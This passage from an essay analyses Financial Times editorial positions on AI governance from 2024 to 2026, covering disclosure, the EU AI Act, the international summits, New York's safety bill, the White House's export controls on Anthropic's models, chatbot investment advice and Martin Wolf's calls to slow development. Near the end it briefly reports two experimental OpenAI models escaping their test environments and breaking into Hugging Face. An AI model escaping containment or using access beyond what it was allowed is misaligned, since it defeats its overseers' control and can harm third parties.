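History supports the point about speed. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. The whole field gained, but Google helped create its own most dangerous competitor. That gives companies good reason to keep their next idea secret, even if they would all be better off sharing. This is an argument for requiring disclosure by law, as the editorial board wanted, because no company would have to go first. The argument is weaker if developers in other countries can read the disclosures without making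 any of their own.

The claim about safety is weaker. Outside researchers can find flaws sooner when they know more about a model, but rivals, including careless ones, can also copy it sooner. For anyone who thinks AI is already developing too fast to control, "more rapid" is a drawback. The editorial board also doesn't discuss misuse. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI that their models are "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons, and treats this as a reason for more transparency. That is right for test results and safeguards, but it would be reckless to publish the exact method that got a model to help.

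Companies could give the dangerous details to regulators in confidence and publish the rest. The editorial board's request that company experts "collaborate with regulators" is compatible with this, though confidential reports would not build the public trust the board hoped to gain. But a company that publishes alarming behaviour from its tests may get worse headlines than one that publishes nothing. Fortune (2025) argued that companies should disclose such results with enough context for the public to understand them, but conceded that nobody seemed to have worked out how.

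## The EU AI Act, later summits and the debate on slowing down, 2024 to 2026

### The EU AI Act

European negotiators agreed the EU AI Act in December 2023, and it became law in 2024. In its May 2024 editorial on openness, the FT's editorial board welcomed the Act in passing. No editorial devoted to the Act seems to be available outside the paywall, so this remark is the best evidence of the board's view.

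The FT's news coverage of the Act is easier to find, but it doesn't represent the editorial board's views. Ben's Bites, an AI newsletter, lists an FT news feature on how the Act became a favourite example for people who think the EU cares more about regulation than innovation. Reporting that criticism doesn't mean the FT shares it. In July 2025 the FT also reported that the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas and other European companies wanted Brussels to halt the Act. Ekaterina Abramova replied in a letter to the paper, quoted in London Business School's *Asimov’s assertions on AI were never more relevant* (2025). She accepted the companies' worries about competitiveness as valid, but called it "misguided" to see regulation as inherently obstructive.

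The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* gives examples from schools, where the Act bans programs that try to read pupils' emotions and treats programs that adapt lessons to pupils' results as high-risk. This approach is fairly close to the board's 2023 idea of reserving the strictest checks for a few critical areas. Companies that make general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data, a modest version of the input transparency the board asked for in 2024.

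The European Commission later proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, to postpone the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The proposal would also stop requiring registration for systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. In her essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Nicoletta Rangone objects that "preparatory" systems can still do damage, for instance by flagging taxpayers as suspicious.

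The Commission can't change the Act without approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Rangone's essay, based on a talk from December 2025, treats the delay as a proposal. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, so the Act already binds AI companies even if the high-risk duties are delayed.

If the board still holds its 2023 view, it has some reason to dislike the delay, since the high-risk duties are the part of the Act closest to the pre-approval it wanted. But it also wanted proportionate rules, and even Rangone, a critic of the Omnibus, thinks the Act's complexity could undermine legal certainty.

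### From Seoul to New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley came to focus on investment. In Seoul in May 2024, experts presented an interim scientific report on AI risks, and more companies brought safety frameworks setting out how they plan to keep their models safe and secure. France renamed the next meeting the AI Action Summit. In Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109bn of private investment, and the president of the European Commission announced a €200bn fund.

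In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the summit's organisers moved discussion of the full safety report to a back room, while talks on companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around Paris. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety."

Ó hÉigeartaigh belongs to the AI safety community, which had hoped for a different summit, so he may be a harsh judge of the mood. By his account, though, not everyone had lost interest in the risks. The US and Britain both refused to sign the final statement, but Britain complained that the text did not adequately address global governance and national security. He concluded that work on extreme risks should have separate, narrower meetings, partly because the US was more likely to join those.

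By the New Delhi summit in early 2026, the US delegation was promoting the "American AI Stack", meaning American chips, models and applications, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026).

It is unclear whether the board wrote an editorial about any of these three summits. It probably published its call for more disclosure within days of the Seoul meeting. Its editorials from spring 2026 suggest that it hadn't accepted the turn away from safety, at least for the most capable models.

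### State laws and a note from Lex

The Financial Times' *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, which covers American state laws, probably dates from June 2025. The words "Lex has learned" identify it as a Lex note, although it reads a lot like an editorial from the board.

Lex wrote about a New York bill that would make large developers plan how to reduce the risk of mass casualties or large financial losses. They would also have to withhold models that posed an "unreasonable risk" and report incidents to the state within three days. California had come close to passing a similar safety law the year before. Lex thought such bills had flaws and might slow innovation, but preferred them to doing nothing.

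The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI backer, wanted rules to target the people who use models rather than the models themselves. Lex argued that this makes little sense for AI agents, which do most of their work without user input. It also revealed that a lobby group founded by the firm had proposed exempting any developer with $50bn or less in AI revenue, which would have exempted OpenAI, Meta and Google. New York's governor signed an amended version of the bill that December.

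Lex made its case partly to investors, reminding them what happened to Lehman Brothers' shareholders. The editorial board may well agree, but it didn't sign the column, and it is unclear whether the board took a position on either state's bill.

### The White House and Anthropic

The evidence on federal policy is better. QOSHE, a website that lists newspaper opinion pieces, marks seven FT articles on AI from March to June 2026 as "The FT View". Only their headlines and one-line summaries are freely available. Subeditors often write these, so they are only a rough guide to the board's conclusions and don't show its reasons.

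| Date in 2026 | Headline | Summary, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 March | Iran and the rising perils of AI in warfare | Limits on lethal autonomous weapons are urgent |
| 17 April | The risks of Mythos are no myth | America trusts the AI industry too much to police itself |
| 1 May | The irresistible rise of authorial AI | People must get used to machine-written text and its quirks |
| 27 May | Preventing a "Chernobyl moment" in AI | The planned US order on model tests would be an important "first step" |
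| 5 June | The ethical dilemmas of AI | The question is how to manage the uncertainties |
| 10 June | Trump's AI fund idea is good politics, but bad economics | Schemes for spreading AI's benefits could do more harm than good |
| 16 June | The White House's capricious controls on Anthropic | Opaque US policy could hold back AI development |

The April editorial is about Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that Anthropic restricted access to it. The US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had just called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about the model. An Irish Times (2026) editorial published two days after the FT's reached much the same conclusion, calling self-regulation "a dangerous myth".

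In May the White House planned an executive order that would set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. It invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony, then cancelled the event about three hours beforehand. President Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe the order as so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

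The board's support for this order is a little surprising, because a voluntary review depends on the companies' cooperation, and six weeks earlier the board had complained about trusting them too much. It presumably called the order a "first step" because it wanted something stricter to follow.

The mention of Chernobyl contrasts with the board's 2023 suggestion that consumer AI be regulated like aviation, by learning from accidents. The 1986 reactor explosion is the standard example of an accident that people would want to prevent rather than learn from afterwards. If the text of the editorial matches its headline, the board had moved towards checking models before release, which its 2023 proposal left to voluntary principles.

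The White House released a slimmer order on 2 June that ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later it put Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Critics said this amounted to licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July, according to an analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request.

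"Capricious" seems a fair word, because a company that had read the June order carefully would have had no reason to expect the controls. The board can also consistently want the government to test models and object when it blocks them without published rules. But the summary of the June editorial gives only the harm to AI development as a reason, and doesn't mention whether the controls made anyone safer.

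Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they did. It argues that restrictions on valuable technology never fully stop it from spreading, and that a clampdown just before release does not slow the development of better models. The second objection also applies to the testing order the board had welcomed. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before submitting it for review, and any harm from that use would come before the test.

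The government was also penalising companies that set their own limits. On 5 June, Chatham House reports, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. In March the board had called for limits on autonomous weapons, though it probably wanted governments to set them.

Two signed articles from these months are easy to confuse with the editorials. One urged the US to keep China away from the most advanced technology, and the other called the suspension of Mythos a gift to Beijing.

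### AI and small investors

In July 2026 the board wrote about the use of AI in retail investing and worried mainly about too much regulation. The Slovak daily Hospodárske noviny published the editorial on 8 July, crediting the Financial Times, under the title *Ako umelá inteligencia mení svet retailových investícií* (2026) ("How artificial intelligence is changing the world of retail investing"). Its subheading warns that excessive regulation could slow innovation and harm savers. Al Bayan printed an Arabic version about a week later.

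The editorial is about people who ask a chatbot which shares to buy or how to pay off their debts. According to research the board cites, 20% of British adults are open to letting an AI model make financial decisions for them. The board sees real benefits in this, because chatbots are increasingly replacing personal finance books and blogs and can fit their answers to the person asking.

That also creates the legal problem. The Financial Times explains that British law distinguishes formal advice from general guidance. Formal advice is tailored to one person's circumstances and comes from a regulated adviser, who must register, meet fiduciary duties and make strict disclosures. General guidance includes material such as a web page about investment strategies. A chatbot is open to everybody, like the web page, but its answers can be as personal as an adviser's.

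Suppose a woman of 60 tells a chatbot her age, her savings and when she wants to retire, and it suggests putting everything into technology shares. If a regulated adviser had told her the same, she could seek compensation after a crash, but she has no equivalent protection when the advice comes from a chatbot. The Mills report, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found that only 40% of people surveyed understood this.

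The board recommends fairly light remedies. Chatbots should display a warning whenever someone could mistake an answer for investment advice. Services that carry adverts, as ChatGPT has started to do, will have to follow British disclosure rules for sponsored financial content. Schools should teach personal finance, including what AI tools can and can't do. The board thinks regulation will always lag behind the technology, so it puts most of its hope in education.

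The board cites the regulator's Retail Distribution Review, which stopped advisers from taking hidden commissions from investment firms, as evidence against stricter rules. Advice became more expensive for ordinary customers, and many went without. The board says overregulation pushed people towards online "finfluencers", whose information was worse.

The warning is fair, but the comparison with chatbots is loose. If a human adviser has to charge £1,000 for a few hours' work, a customer with £10,000 to invest loses a tenth of it. A chatbot company can spread the cost of following the rules over millions of users. Compensation claims, however, grow with the number of users, and a company facing them might stop its chatbot from discussing investments in Britain, which would hurt savers in roughly the way the board fears.

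Warnings tell people about the gap in protection but don't close it, so a saver who reads one and still loses money has no claim. The board doesn't discuss making AI companies liable for bad advice, even in limited cases. The Arabic version also mentions ChatGPT without disclosing the FT's agreement with OpenAI.

The July editorial doesn't necessarily contradict the spring ones. A bad share tip can ruin a family financially, but that is a familiar kind of harm, and Britain already has a regulator for it.

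### Martin Wolf and the calls to slow down

Martin Wolf wants much more government control than the board has publicly asked for. In a signed Financial Times column, *We have to manage the AI revolution* (17 June 2026), he warned that civilisation might not survive the shocks AI threatens. He cited an International Labour Organization estimate that only 3.3% of the world's jobs are in the group most exposed to generative AI. He agreed that scepticism about the speed of change was justified, but thought uncertainty was a reason to prepare.

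Wolf wanted new AI software to go through something like the testing regime for medicines. The board had made the same comparison in 2023, but only for a few critical uses. He also wanted owners, managers and officials to face civil and criminal penalties for damage caused by AI. Civil liability could give the 60-year-old investor a legal claim, which the board's warnings do not give her.

Wolf and the board may also disagree about sharing the wealth AI creates. Wolf thinks a good part of it "must be shared", or a few companies and people will gain enough power to threaten democracy. A week earlier the board had warned that plans to share the gains could cause more problems than they solve. But the board was criticising Trump's proposed fund, and Wolf doesn't say how he would share the wealth, so they might both accept an ordinary tax.

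Wolf's most ambitious demand is for a global agreement on testing and liability, ideally built around the US and China. He has a good reason for wanting one, because Anthropic had written that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible, but it can't control what its competitors do. He doesn't explain how to get the two governments to agree, or how each would check that the other was complying. Until they agree, he is fairly happy for the EU to act as the world's regulator.

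In September the heads of the AI companies joined the debate on slowing down. Two experimental OpenAI models had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. Sam Altman told staff he was willing to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We must pace the frontier", and Elon Musk agreed with it.

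*Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), a 14 September editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, described a voluntary slowdown as desirable but suggested that the calls for one were little more than "performative virtue signalling". The large AI companies had issued about $320bn of bonds that year, and Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $2tn, which gives strong reason to doubt that the calls were sincere. But the newspaper also reported that Altman might postpone OpenAI's flotation over safety concerns. Such a delay would be expensive, which suggests the calls may not be only for show.

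The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (21 September 2026) is more supportive. It accepts that slowing innovation will be practically and politically hard, but calls it the right decision.

It is unclear whether the FT's board wrote about the September calls. In 2023 it dismissed pauses as pointless without clearer governance. By that standard, a slowdown that any company can abandon when a rival gets ahead would be pointless too, though one under the kind of agreement Wolf proposed in June might not be.
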